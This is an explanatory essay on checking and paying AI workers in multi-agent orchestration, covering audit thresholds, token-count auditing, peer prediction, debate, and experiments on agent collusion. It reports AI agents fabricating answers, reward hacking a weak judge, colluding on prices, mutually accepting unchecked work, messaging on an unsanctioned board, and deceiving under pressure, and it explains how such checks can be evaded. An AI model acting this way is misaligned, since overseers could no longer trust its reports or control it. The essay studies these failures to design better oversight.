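An action is repeat-safe, or idempotent, if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Writing 84,000 in the row for contract 63 is repeat-safe, but adding 84,000 to a running total isn't.

A payment is safe to repeat if the request carries an identifier, such as "contract 63, first instalment", and the bank keeps a list of the identifiers it has processed. If the bank receives the same identifier again, it returns the earlier receipt without paying. The orchestrator has to create the identifier, because two agents working on the same subtask might choose different ones.

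In November 2026, some purchases and plan changes on claude.ai didn't take effect immediately. Anthropic told customers they didn't need to pay again because it was still applying the delayed payments. An agent that mistook the delay for a failure might have paid twice.

Many email systems don't check for identifiers like this. The workers can write drafts instead of sending messages themselves, and a single program can send the drafts and record each one it sends. If that program crashes after sending a message but before recording it, it should look in the sent folder before trying again.

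A checkpoint is a saved state from which another worker can continue. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a crash. John Young's approximation from 1974 puts the best interval at

√(2 × time to save × average time between crashes)

If saving takes six seconds and a worker crashes every five hours on average, the best interval is about eight minutes.

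An agent's checkpoint should include its conversation, the files it has changed, the versions of the documents it has read and the identifiers of any actions it has taken. Without those identifiers, the next worker may repeat the actions. A checkpoint also preserves mistakes, so the orchestrator should save one just after checking the work. Otherwise, if the first worker mistakenly used a pre-tax amount, its replacement will start from the wrong figure.

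## Audits and payments for workers that would rather not do the work

A worker may reply on time with an amount it made up to avoid the effort of reading the contract. Its error rate depends on what it expects to gain, whereas voting and reliability scores treat error rates as fixed. The orchestrator can change the worker's expected gain by choosing how often to audit, how much to pay and what a worker loses when an audit catches it.

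### The audit threshold

Suppose the company pays R for each contract and reading the contract costs the worker c. The company audits each reply with probability a. It pays for every reply it doesn't audit and for every audited reply that is right. If an audit finds a made-up amount, the worker gets nothing and pays a penalty P.

An honest worker ends up with R − c. A worker that makes up the amount saves c, but it receives R only with probability 1 − a and pays P with probability a. Honest work is at least as good when

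R − c ≥ (1 − a)R − aP

Subtracting R from both sides and rearranging gives

a ≥ c / (R + P)

A worker loses R + P in total when an audit catches it. With R = 1, c = 0.4 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.2, or 40 audits for the 200 contracts. If the company can't impose a penalty, the threshold is 0.4, or 80 audits.

This assumes that honest replies always pass an audit and made-up ones always fail. Let e be the probability that an honest reply fails and g the probability that a made-up one passes. The threshold then becomes

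a ≥ c / ((1 − e − g)(R + P))

The required audit probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.21 for a contract reader that is right 95% of the time, but it rises to 20 for the primality cheat, which is right 99% of the time without computing anything. A probability can't exceed 1, so even auditing every answer wouldn't deter the cheat. The orchestrator would need to set a penalty of at least 39 or audit intermediate results as well.

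Raising the penalty lets the company audit less, but it makes an honest worker's income less predictable. At the threshold, a reader with a 5% error rate expects to lose about 4.2 per job, whatever the penalty is. With P = 1, it loses 2 about twice per job. With P = 19, it loses 20 in about one job in five, which a small worker might not be able to afford.

### Paying several workers

*Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2013) studies an orchestrator that gives the same task to several workers. Each worker either does the task or makes up an answer. With some probability, the orchestrator audits all the replies, pays the honest workers and fines the others. Otherwise, it accepts the majority's answer and fines nobody, since the majority may be wrong. The paper compares three rules for paying workers when there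 is no audit. The table gives the lowest audit rate that makes honesty the only stable outcome for workers acting alone, with R = 1 and c = 0.4.

| Without an audit, the orchestrator pays | Penalty of 1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Only the majority | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Nobody | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Paying only the workers who give the majority answer requires the most audits, because it can reward them for agreeing on a false one. Suppose there are three workers and no audits. If two are honest, the third earns 0.6 by reading the contract and nothing by lying. If two return the same false amount, the third earns 1 by repeating it and loses 0.4 by telling the truth. So whether all three are honest or all three return the same false amount, no worker gains by being the only one to switch. To make telling the truth the better choice when the others lie, the audit rate must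 exceed (R + c)/(2R + P), where R is the payment, c is the cost of doing the work and P is the penalty. If R and P are both 1, that threshold is one third even when the work costs nothing. Copies of one model could return the same false amount without communicating, for example if they all report zero when a file won't open.

Under the last rule, workers earn nothing unless an audit confirms their answer, so the work is worth accepting only if the audit rate is at least c/R. With one worker and a penalty of 1, this rule is cheaper than paying everyone if an audit costs less than 3.

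Workers may also form secret groups. In the paper's model, either one member does the task and the rest copy the answer, or they all return the same false answer. When the orchestrator pays everyone, a third of the usual audit rate is enough to keep a group of three honest, because its members share the work of one reading. The orchestrator doesn't know who belongs to which group, so it has to set the rate high enough for workers acting alone.

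Fernández Anta and colleagues find that an orchestrator that can choose the number of workers does best with a single audited worker, whether that worker is a volunteer or a paid contractor. The right audit rate is enough to make one worker honest, so a second would only add another payment. For volunteers, who lose practically nothing by doing the computation, a tiny audit rate is enough.

That conclusion depends on the paper's assumption that honest workers never make mistakes. Audits give workers a reason to read the contracts, but the company still needs votes or checks to correct what they misread.

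The orchestrator also has to commit to its audit rate, because once every worker is honest, audits find nothing and the orchestrator has an incentive to skip them. Suppose an audit costs 2, accepting a wrong answer costs 9, and the orchestrator decides each time whether to audit. In equilibrium with one worker, the worker cheats 20% of the time, the orchestrator audits 20% of the time, and it accepts a wrong answer 16% of the time. Committing to a rate just above 20% would make the worker honest. The company could have a program choose the audits at random and publish each draw afterwards.

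### Unknown costs and new names

The worker knows what each contract costs to read, though the company may not, and it will cheat where cheating saves the most. Suppose 180 short contracts cost 0.3 each to read, 20 long ones cost 0.9 each, and R + P is 2. The long ones need an audit rate of 45%, and applying that rate to every contract takes 90 audits. If the company can tell long contracts from short ones, it can keep the 45% rate for the long ones and audit only 15% of the short ones, which takes 36 audits. Page counts would probably be enough to tell them apart.

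The company can't collect the penalty P from a worker that can leave and return under a new name. If the company also pays on delivery and audits later, the worker keeps the payment R too. Its loss from being caught is then zero instead of R + P, so no audit rate will deter it from skipping the work.

Delaying payment solves much of this problem. Suppose the company holds back the payment for a batch of 20 contracts, audits one at random and pays nothing for the batch if the worker made up the amount it reported for that contract. A worker that makes up k amounts saves 0.4k but has a k in 20 chance of losing 20, an expected loss of k, so honest work is better. The company audits only 5% of the contracts and never has to collect a fine. But an honest worker would also lose the payment for one batch in 20 through an ordinary mistake, so it would be fairer to withhold payment only for signs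 of fabrication, such as a quoted sentence that isn't in the contract.

A deposit can replace the penalty. With a 5% audit rate and immediate payment for unaudited replies, a worker must stand to lose 7 for each made-up amount that an audit finds, in addition to the payment for that contract. A single deposit of 7 wouldn't be enough for all 200 contracts, because a worker that made up every amount would save 80 and lose only about 17 (the deposit and ten payments). The company would have to require a deposit of about 70 or limit how many unaudited contracts one worker can hold. Someone other than the company should hold the money, because a company that keeps forfeited deposits gains by failing good work.

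The company can also discourage caught workers from returning under new names by requiring every newcomer to read ten audited contracts without pay. If that work costs a worker 4 in total, the audit threshold for later contracts falls from 40% to 8%, because a caught worker must bear that cost again to return. The ten-audit BOINC formula compared by Christoforou and colleagues could serve this purpose. BOINC's previous rule also made a good reputation slow to earn and quick to lose. Honest newcomers must do the unpaid work too, so some may never join.

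A worker can also build a good record on small contracts and then cheat on a large one. Suppose its record is worth 12 in future earnings. An audit rate of 3% is then enough to keep it honest on an ordinary contract. But a task that costs the worker 40 to do and pays 60 needs an audit rate of at least 40/(60 + 12), or about 56%. The audit rate therefore has to depend on the task as well as the worker's record. A record is worth nothing to a worker on its last task before it leaves, so the company should hold back some earlier payments until it has audited that task.

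### Services that charge by the token

When the company buys readings from a model provider, the provider is the strategic worker, and c is what it saves by taking a shortcut. Most providers charge by the token, which creates another way to cheat. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as "Dam" and "ascus", the provider can report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four tokens instead of two, while the customer sees the same word.

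If the provider has to publish the model's probabilities for each token, some false divisions of the text into tokens become implausible. Finding the plausible division with the most tokens is computationally hard, but a provider can still profit from a simple procedure that splits a few tokens and checks whether the result is plausible. In tests with Llama-3.2-1B at a high temperature, as in creative writing, a provider using this procedure could overcharge by up to 11.2% when the service allowed nearly all possible tokens, but by only 0.28% when it excluded more of the unlikely ones. A provider that pads its token counts can also advertise a lower price per token than an honest competitor and earn the same from each answer, so customers who compare prices per token may choose the dishonest provider.

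The paper's remedy is to charge by the character, since the customer can count characters. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens and averages four characters per token would charge $2.50 per million characters. Its average profit would stay about the same, though it would earn less on languages and texts with fewer characters per token.

Alternatively, an auditor can check the token counts a provider reports. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a method in which the auditor uses the model's token probabilities to estimate how many tokens each answer would normally need. A running score starts at 1, rises when the provider reports more tokens than the estimate and falls when it reports fewer. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which happens to an honest provider with probability at most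 5%, however long the audit lasts. In experiments with several ways of misreporting, the auditor caught the provider within about 70 answers. For a closed model, the provider would have to give the auditor access to the probabilities.

Neither remedy prevents a provider from making the answers themselves longer. A fixed price per contract would prevent this, but the provider would then be paid the same whether a cheap model or a good one read the contract. To remove the gain from switching to the cheap model, the payment has to depend on quality.

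### Paying for quality

Paying for quality is difficult when good and bad models often give the same result. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) uses figures from a coding leaderboard on which Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%. On those figures, if Sonnet costs the provider 1 unit per task, Opus costs about 3.36. If the customer pays only for success, using Opus raises the provider's chance of payment by 11 percentage points. The payment must therefore be at least 2.36/0.11, or about 21.5 units, to make Opus worthwhile for the provider. The provider then expects to receive 61% of that, about 13 units, for work that costs it 3.36.

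The audit threshold also applies here, with every result audited, e = 0.39 and g = 0.5. R + P must be about 21.5, so using a fine for part of that sum would make the contract much cheaper. If the customer paid 11.7 for a success and charged 9.7 for a failure, the provider would still prefer Opus and would just cover its costs. Many contracts can't include fines, so the customer has to offer the whole 21.5 as a reward.

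The paper is mainly about customers who can leave at any time. If a customer pays per success but leaves after the first one, the provider gets one payment whichever model it uses. It then has no reason to use Opus, which costs about 2.75 times as much to reach that success. When both sides know how long the contract will last, the cheapest contract is one where the customer pays only if every task succeeds. But if the customer can leave after the first failure, it never pays anything under this contract, so the provider again has no reason to use Opus.

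Under the proposed contract, the customer pays a fixed sum on leaving if the record of successes and failures is at least as likely with the promised model as with the cheaper one. For these two models, that means a success rate above about 55.5%. The provider then does at least as well by using the promised model, no matter when the customer leaves. But an honest provider gets nothing if the first task fails and the customer then leaves, which can happen 39% of the time. A more lenient version limits the chance of denying an honest provider payment to any chosen level, but requires a larger payment.

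The fixed sum is also the same after one task as after a hundred, because the contract minimises the largest possible payment instead of the average payment. Velasevic and colleagues acknowledge that the customer needs bargaining power to get these terms. In practice, providers usually set their own prices.

In a calculation with leaderboard data, a contract designed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more profitable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made it more profitable than every other Claude model listed. But a contract that deters one cheap model can fail to deter another that is both worse and more expensive.

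Better evaluation makes the difference between models easier to see, but it costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that start with a cheap check and pay for a careful one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. In one test, the cheap check measured whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and in the careful one a person compared the answer with a reference answer from GPT-4. The best contract paid $0.03 for each long answer without the careful check. It sent short answers to a person and paid $0.47 for each one that beat the reference. Assuming that each winning answer was worth $2, the customer's expected gain was $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that used only the cheap check.

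In the calculation, the provider could choose only between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o. A real provider could also tell its cheapest model to write at least 251 characters and collect $0.03 each time. The customer would have to recalculate the contract with that option included.

The same paper shows why simply auditing less and paying more is a poor solution. Suppose the company pays only for audited contracts. The worker's expected income is the same whether the company audits 40% of contracts and pays 1 for each, audits 4% and pays 10, or audits 0.4% and pays 100, but the company spends less on audits each time. In theory, it should keep cutting audits and raising the payment forever. In practice, the worker would go unpaid for hundreds of contracts at a time, and the company might not be able to afford the payment when it came due. Saig and colleagues avoid this by requiring,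 for example, that an inspection can only lower a payment.

### What a payment means to a language model

All of these results assume that a worker compares the expected gain from each option and chooses the largest. A provider deciding which model to run probably does something close to that. But if the genuine model fails to open contract 63 and makes up an amount, nobody at the provider has decided to cheat. A fine may persuade the provider to retrain the model or add a check, but until then the model is just as likely to make up the next amount.

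An audit can affect the model itself if its result is used as a reward in training. In simulations by Christoforou and colleagues, workers learn this way instead of calculating the threshold. Each worker cheats with some probability. After cheating, it raises that probability if the payoff was higher than it expected and lowers it if the payoff was lower. After honest work, it makes the opposite adjustments.

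Suppose such a worker expects at least 0.1 per contract, with R = 1, c = 0.4, P = 1 and an audit rate of 0.2. Cheating and honest work both earn 0.6 on average, so the worker tends to do more of whatever it already does most. A worker that always cheats starts to change only when cheating earns less than 0.1, which requires an audit rate above 45%. A worker that has become completely honest never tries cheating, so it stays honest even at an audit rate of 1%, where cheating would earn 0.98. The audit threshold predicts neither result. These learners are far simpler than language models, but training a language model also requires some honest attempts to reward, and the training can also reward made-up answers that pass the audit.

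The company could instead tell the model about the audits in its instructions. The agents in *DecepEval* deceived more often under pressure to succeed, but the study didn't vary the audit rate or the penalty. It therefore doesn't show that a model told to expect audits on 40% of its work is more honest than one told to expect 4%. The tests by Velasevic and colleagues and by Saig and colleagues don't show this either, because they used models' recorded scores and costs to calculate what a profit-seeking provider would do.

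The company can run the missing experiment itself. It can plant contracts that won't open, tell the model that it audits none, a tenth or half of the replies, and count how often the model makes up an amount instead of reporting the problem. Detecting a fall in the share of made-up amounts from 4% to 2% would take about 1,100 readings at each stated audit rate. If the share doesn't fall as the stated rate rises, announcing more audits won't make the model more honest, and the money would be better spent on checking its answers.

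## Strategic workers whose answers nobody can check

An audit can settle what a contract says the company owes. Suppose the company also wants to know whether the termination clause in each of its 200 contracts is risky. Two experienced lawyers may disagree about a clause, and a third opinion doesn't prove either wrong. The audit threshold doesn't help here, because an audit can't show that a worker reported something other than its honest judgement.

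### Errors only where they pay

Suppose worker A misjudges a random 5% of the 200 clauses, measured against what a large panel of lawyers would conclude. Worker B judges 190 correctly but calls ten risky clauses from one supplier safe, because it gains whenever that supplier's contracts go through. Both workers are 95% reliable. But if the contracts containing those ten clauses account for half of the company's spending, A misjudges an average of 0.5 of the ten, while B misjudges them all.

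Planted tasks may even make B look better than A. If the company plants 60 clauses that its lawyers settled last year, none of them from that supplier, A gets about three wrong and B gets none wrong. A score based on past results will then give B's votes more weight, even though B's record is evidence only about clauses where it has nothing to gain.

The company can learn more by changing what B gains and watching whether its judgement changes. It could show B each clause twice, in separate requests, under a different supplier's name each time. Random errors should favour each supplier equally often. B's judgement might change on 12 clauses, with 11 of the changes favouring the same supplier. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in only about one test in 160. The company can run this test without knowing the right answers, but it has to guess what B gains from, and the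 wording of a clause may reveal the real supplier anyway.

### Paying a worker for predicting its peer

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, is designed to reward honest reports even when the orchestrator doesn't know what a worker stands to gain elsewhere. It scores a worker by how well its report predicts another worker's report on the same clause.

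Suppose two workers each find 20% of the clauses risky. When one finds a clause risky, the other does too 40% of the time. When one finds a clause safe, the other finds it risky 15% of the time.

The simplest scheme pays both workers 1 whenever their reports agree. But a worker that finds a clause risky expects the other to say "safe" 60% of the time, so it earns more by saying "safe" too, and the company doesn't get the warning it wants.

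Peer prediction instead treats each report as a forecast. If the worker says "risky", the orchestrator forecasts a 40% chance that the other will say "risky". If the worker says "safe", the forecast is 15%. The worker's score is

1 − (x − q)²

where q is the forecast and x is 1 if the other worker says "risky" and 0 otherwise. A worker that finds a clause risky and says so scores 0.64 if the other agrees and 0.84 if it doesn't, or 0.76 on average. The table gives the expected pay under both schemes when the other worker is honest.

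| Worker's judgement | Agreement pay for "risky" | Agreement pay for "safe" | Peer prediction for "risky" | Peer prediction for "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Safe | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Under peer prediction, the honest report earns more in both rows because the scoring rule is proper, meaning the expected score is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

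The advantage is small, however. A worker that always said "safe" without reading anything would average 0.8375, compared with 0.85 for an honest reader. If reading a clause costs the worker 0.4, the company must multiply the scores by 32 to make reading worthwhile. It could then subtract 26.8 from each scaled score to bring an honest worker's average pay down to 0.4. But the worker would then owe about 18 whenever it said "safe" and the other worker said "risky".

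At that scale, a worker loses 2 on average for a false report. If B gains more than 2 from each of the supplier's contracts, it will still lie about those ten clauses.

### When saying nothing useful pays more

If both workers always say "safe", each scores 0.9775 on every clause, above the average of 0.85 for honest reporting. Neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though the reports contain no information. Always saying "risky" is also an equilibrium, but each worker scores only 0.64.

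The method also depends on the two workers' judgements being related. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes an attempt to make graders honest by scoring each one against a statistic unrelated to the grader's own observations. A grader can then score at least as well by always giving the same report as by reporting honestly.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) lists every equilibrium for cases with two possible answers. It shows that a suitable scoring rule rewards honesty more than any other informative equilibrium, and that a further small change rewards honesty more than the uninformative ones too.

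*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the original method assumes the orchestrator and the workers all know the 40% and 15% figures. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, removes the need for the orchestrator to know them. It asks many workers for their own answer and a prediction of everyone else's, then rewards answers that are more common than the workers predicted. For example, if 40% of workers call a clause risky but their predictions for "risky" average only 25%, that answer earns a bonus. The method works best with a large group, although later versions suit smaller ones.

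Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a scheme in 2013 that pays workers when their reports on the same clause agree and deducts pay when their reports on different clauses agree. Two workers that always say "safe" agree every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Two honest workers agree on the same clause 76% of the time and on different clauses 68% of the time, so each earns 0.08 on average. According to *Securely Trading Unverifiable Information without Trust* (2019), such schemes work because they pay for the information that two workers' reports share, and altering an honest report can't add any.

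That reasoning assumes that the workers share nothing but their judgements. Suppose both workers call a clause risky whenever it is longer than average, as half the clauses are. They always agree when they judge the same clause and agree half the time when they judge different ones, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, over six times the honest pay. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* cites a study of students grading one another in which a shared shortcut was the best-paying equilibrium. Under one proposed remedy, the orchestrator also asks for the shortcut answer and pays only for information beyond it, but it has to know which shortcut to ask about.

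### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small language model, which they call the expert, to estimate the probabilities. The expert predicts one worker's answer before and after seeing another's. The second worker's score is

ln(probability after) − ln(probability before)

If one worker's answer of "risky" raises the expert's probability that the other will say "risky" from 20% to 40%, the first worker scores 0.69 when the other says "risky" and −0.29 when the other says "safe".

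The theorem shows that if all workers start with the same beliefs, honest answers are an equilibrium that rewards them at least as much as any other. If their beliefs differ, this holds approximately when the group is large and varied. But the theorem assumes that each worker's only private information is its own answer, so it doesn't cover shortcuts such as clause length.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge. In other tests, language-model judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold size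 difference.

A stronger expert can make the results worse. The correlation between workers' scores and the correctness of their answers was 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can already work out the answer, so it learns less from an honest worker.

How closely average scores tracked accuracy also depended on the subject. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities, and in general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Judging whether a clause is risky is probably more like the humanities than mathematics, so the company shouldn't rely on the strongest results.

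The method can also fail when several workers deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four workers, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two workers were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four workers deceived, but the results were mixed when three did. Most of these workers were prompted to deceive. Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a model that training on human feedback had made misleading.

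### Debate

Peer prediction gives the company a score but no explanation of why a clause is risky. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two workers argue for different answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a smaller model, picks the winner.

Suppose one worker says a clause is safe and the other says it is risky because the supplier can leave with seven days' notice. The first replies that clause 14 requires 90 days. The second answers that clause 14 binds only the buyer. The judge can now settle the dispute by reading clause 14, without understanding the rest of the contract.

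The argument that honesty wins depends on this narrowing. A false conclusion needs at least one false step, and an opponent who finds that step can challenge it. The dishonest worker must then defend it with another false claim, which the opponent can also challenge. If each exchange selects one of ten parts, three exchanges narrow an argument of 1,000 steps to one. Since only the winner is rewarded, a worker that expects its opponent to find the false step does better by being honest.

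This assumes the judge can decide the last step. Debate can establish what clause 14 says, but it may end with two lawyers disagreeing about whether seven days' notice is acceptable.

It also assumes that the opponent can find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an objection that it traces to earlier work by Beth Barnes. A dishonest worker can split an easy question into many claims that are hard to check. Suppose it offers 100 claims, and both workers know that one is false but can't tell which. An honest opponent then has a 1% chance of naming the false claim. Arguments of this kind emerged without prompting in earlier experiments.

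#### Newer protocols

One reply is to make the workers write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An efficient honest worker can then always win, but debate saves much less work this way, because it was supposed to require examining only a small part of a long argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two workers different roles. The prover breaks its answer into claims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability. The prover must then pick a probability and argue that it is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can give each claim a 99% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't reliably show that any probability is wrong. If the claims were independent, the chance that all 100 are true would be 37%, so the judge has little reason to accept the conclusion.

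An honest prover can lose in the same way. If each of 100 claims has a true probability of 99.9%, the chance that all of them hold is 90%, but a tiny error in the estimates reduces the calculated chance to 37%. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its claims change slightly. Where no such argument exists, the protocol rejects a correct answer rather than risk accepting a false one. An honest estimator can still win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable computing effort. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

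#### Experiments with debate

The theory doesn't establish how well real models judge a debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. The stronger model proposed an answer, a second copy of it criticised the answer, and the weaker model judged. In three pairs, adding the critic to the proposer's defence reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The other two pairs showed no benefit.

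Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model, not just to judge its answers. They rewarded a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model when a weaker judge accepted its solutions to mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, and the model held that accuracy through much more training. Holding it longer matters more than the two-point gain, because without an answer key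 the company wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for careful explanations. A round of rebuttal helped when the judge was even weaker. It had not helped in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, which involved no training.

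People may gain more from debate than small models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those who heard a single advocate started at 51.3% and stayed near 50%. Comparing the gains exaggerates the benefit of debate because the debate group started lower, but it still finished about nine points ahead.

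Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carried over to related questions, but accuracy rose only from 50.6% to 58.4%, which wasn't statistically significant. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but that drop could be chance. A weighted vote among several people gave the best human result, 65.3%.

All three studies used questions with known answers. Even a correct verdict on a clause may not be enough, because the company also reads the arguments. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can mislead with truthful evidence by how they select and frame it. A worker could lose the argument over clause 14 and still give the company a bad impression of a harmless supplier.

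### Workers that act together

Debate requires opponents that compete with each other, and peer prediction requires workers that don't coordinate their reports. In the audited game of Fernández Anta and colleagues, workers formed secret groups, and the members of each group either all cheated or all stayed honest. Recent experiments test whether language models form such groups without being told to.

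Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, with the same wholesale price and instructions to maximise their own profits. When the agents could message one another privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

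Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers with identical costs also charge the same price when they compete hard. Economists instead look for prices above the competitive level, but Anthropic gives no prices for the version without a channel. Silent collusion is still plausible, because *Institutional AI* (2026) cites studies in which simple learning programs reached prices above the competitive level without communicating.

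*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language models readily kept prices high, but a language model paired with a simple learning program didn't. The language model used its prices to signal cooperation, but the other program couldn't interpret the signals. Mixing different kinds of worker may therefore prevent some collusion.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied a case closer to the company's, in which two agents review each other's work. Each checks a small program for bugs and then accepts or rejects the other's finding. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete log, but the channel between them is too small to carry one. An agent must therefore reject to follow the rules, though the reward usually favours accepting. For each of three models, Cahyono took 15 pairs of agents that had already accepted each other's work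 twice, and changed the conditions. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents accepted.

| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, with a fine and an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, both memories erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |
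| No reward at any time | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the mutual acceptance, but the agents' memories kept it going. Replacing one agent with a fresh one stopped the behaviour only if the reward had also stopped. While the reward continued, mutual acceptance returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model, so mixing language models didn't reliably prevent it. The rate may be lower for agents in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started accepting each other quickly.

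The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. Once the channel could carry complete logs, the agents accepted only two of 135 faulty results. For the company, this means checking that reviewers can open every document they are supposed to read, and starting them with empty memories on each new batch.

Agents may also find communication channels that the orchestrator didn't provide. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

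### Reward-seeking, conformity and deception

Workers that return the same false answer may have learned that doing so is rewarded, may simply behave alike, or may intend to mislead the orchestrator. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but the workers' answers often look the same in all three cases.

Cahyono's experiment is good evidence of learned reward-seeking, since agents that had never received a reward never accepted each other's work. It also shows that removing the reward is a poor test for reward-seeking, because an orchestrator that saw no change might wrongly conclude that the reward was irrelevant.

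Agents can conform without planning to or being rewarded for it. In another of Anthropic's games, the agents could earn more by cooperating over many rounds, but they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment. This lowered everyone's reward, so it is hard to explain as successful collusion. The agents that matched prices without a private channel may have been conforming, cooperating tacitly or both. The private messages about minimum prices are much clearer evidence of deliberate coordination, but the agents weren't necessarily deceiving anyone, since they had instructions to maximise profit.

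Showing deliberate deception requires evidence that the worker believed one thing and reported another. *DecepEval* comes closest, because its agents' reports changed under pressure while the facts stayed the same. Cahyono's evidence is weaker. Some agents noted in their private reasoning that the complete log was missing and accepted the work anyway, so they knew they were breaking the rule. But they rejected faulty work once they could read the logs, which suggests that they had come to treat a summary as good enough, not that they wanted to pass off bad work.

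For judgements like those about the clauses, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) has the most relevant evidence. It used questions without a right answer, recorded what each model believed, and then let it choose a side to defend. The models tended to choose the side that matched the judge's described views rather than the one they had believed beforehand. They may have been trying to win, or they may have learned in training to agree with whoever they were addressing, and the result doesn't show which. Either way, the company shouldn't tell its workers that it hopes to sign the contract.

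## Arranging the whole job: what to check, repeat, pass up or keep

Checks, votes, audits and debates all take extra work, so an orchestrator has to decide which of them each subtask gets. Many recent systems do this in a loop where they plan the subtasks, run them, check the results and revise the plan where a check fails.

### Plan, execute, check, replan

In *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for market research. A planner splits a question into three to twelve sub-questions, notes which depend on which, and gives each to a suitable agent. A checking model marks every answer as complete, partial or incomplete and lists what is missing. The orchestrator retries weak answers or adds sub-questions, keeping what it has found. It stops when 80% of the sub-questions have answers, when confidence is high despite gaps, when a round improves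 results by less than 5%, after three rounds, or after a million tokens.

On 25 questions, the loop scored 4.2 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 3.1 for a single agent with the same tools. It scored 4.1 for source quality, compared with 2.6. Neither score measures whether the answers are true. Claude Opus 4.5 did both the checking inside the loop and the first round of scoring, so the loop could revise its answers to suit the model that would score them. Human experts reviewed the scores and changed fewer than 15% of them. More than three quarters of the runs ended because they reached a limit on rounds or tokens, or stopped making progress.

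The 80% rule may suit a research report, but in the contract job it could stop with 40 amounts missing.

In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes the tests for each subtask before any work starts. Some tests are short programs and others are instructions for a checking model. For a contract, the planner might ask for the net amount, the tax and the total as separate fields, and test that the first two add up to the third. A result must pass every test. After three failed attempts at a subtask, the orchestrator makes a new plan, with a limit of five rounds of planning.

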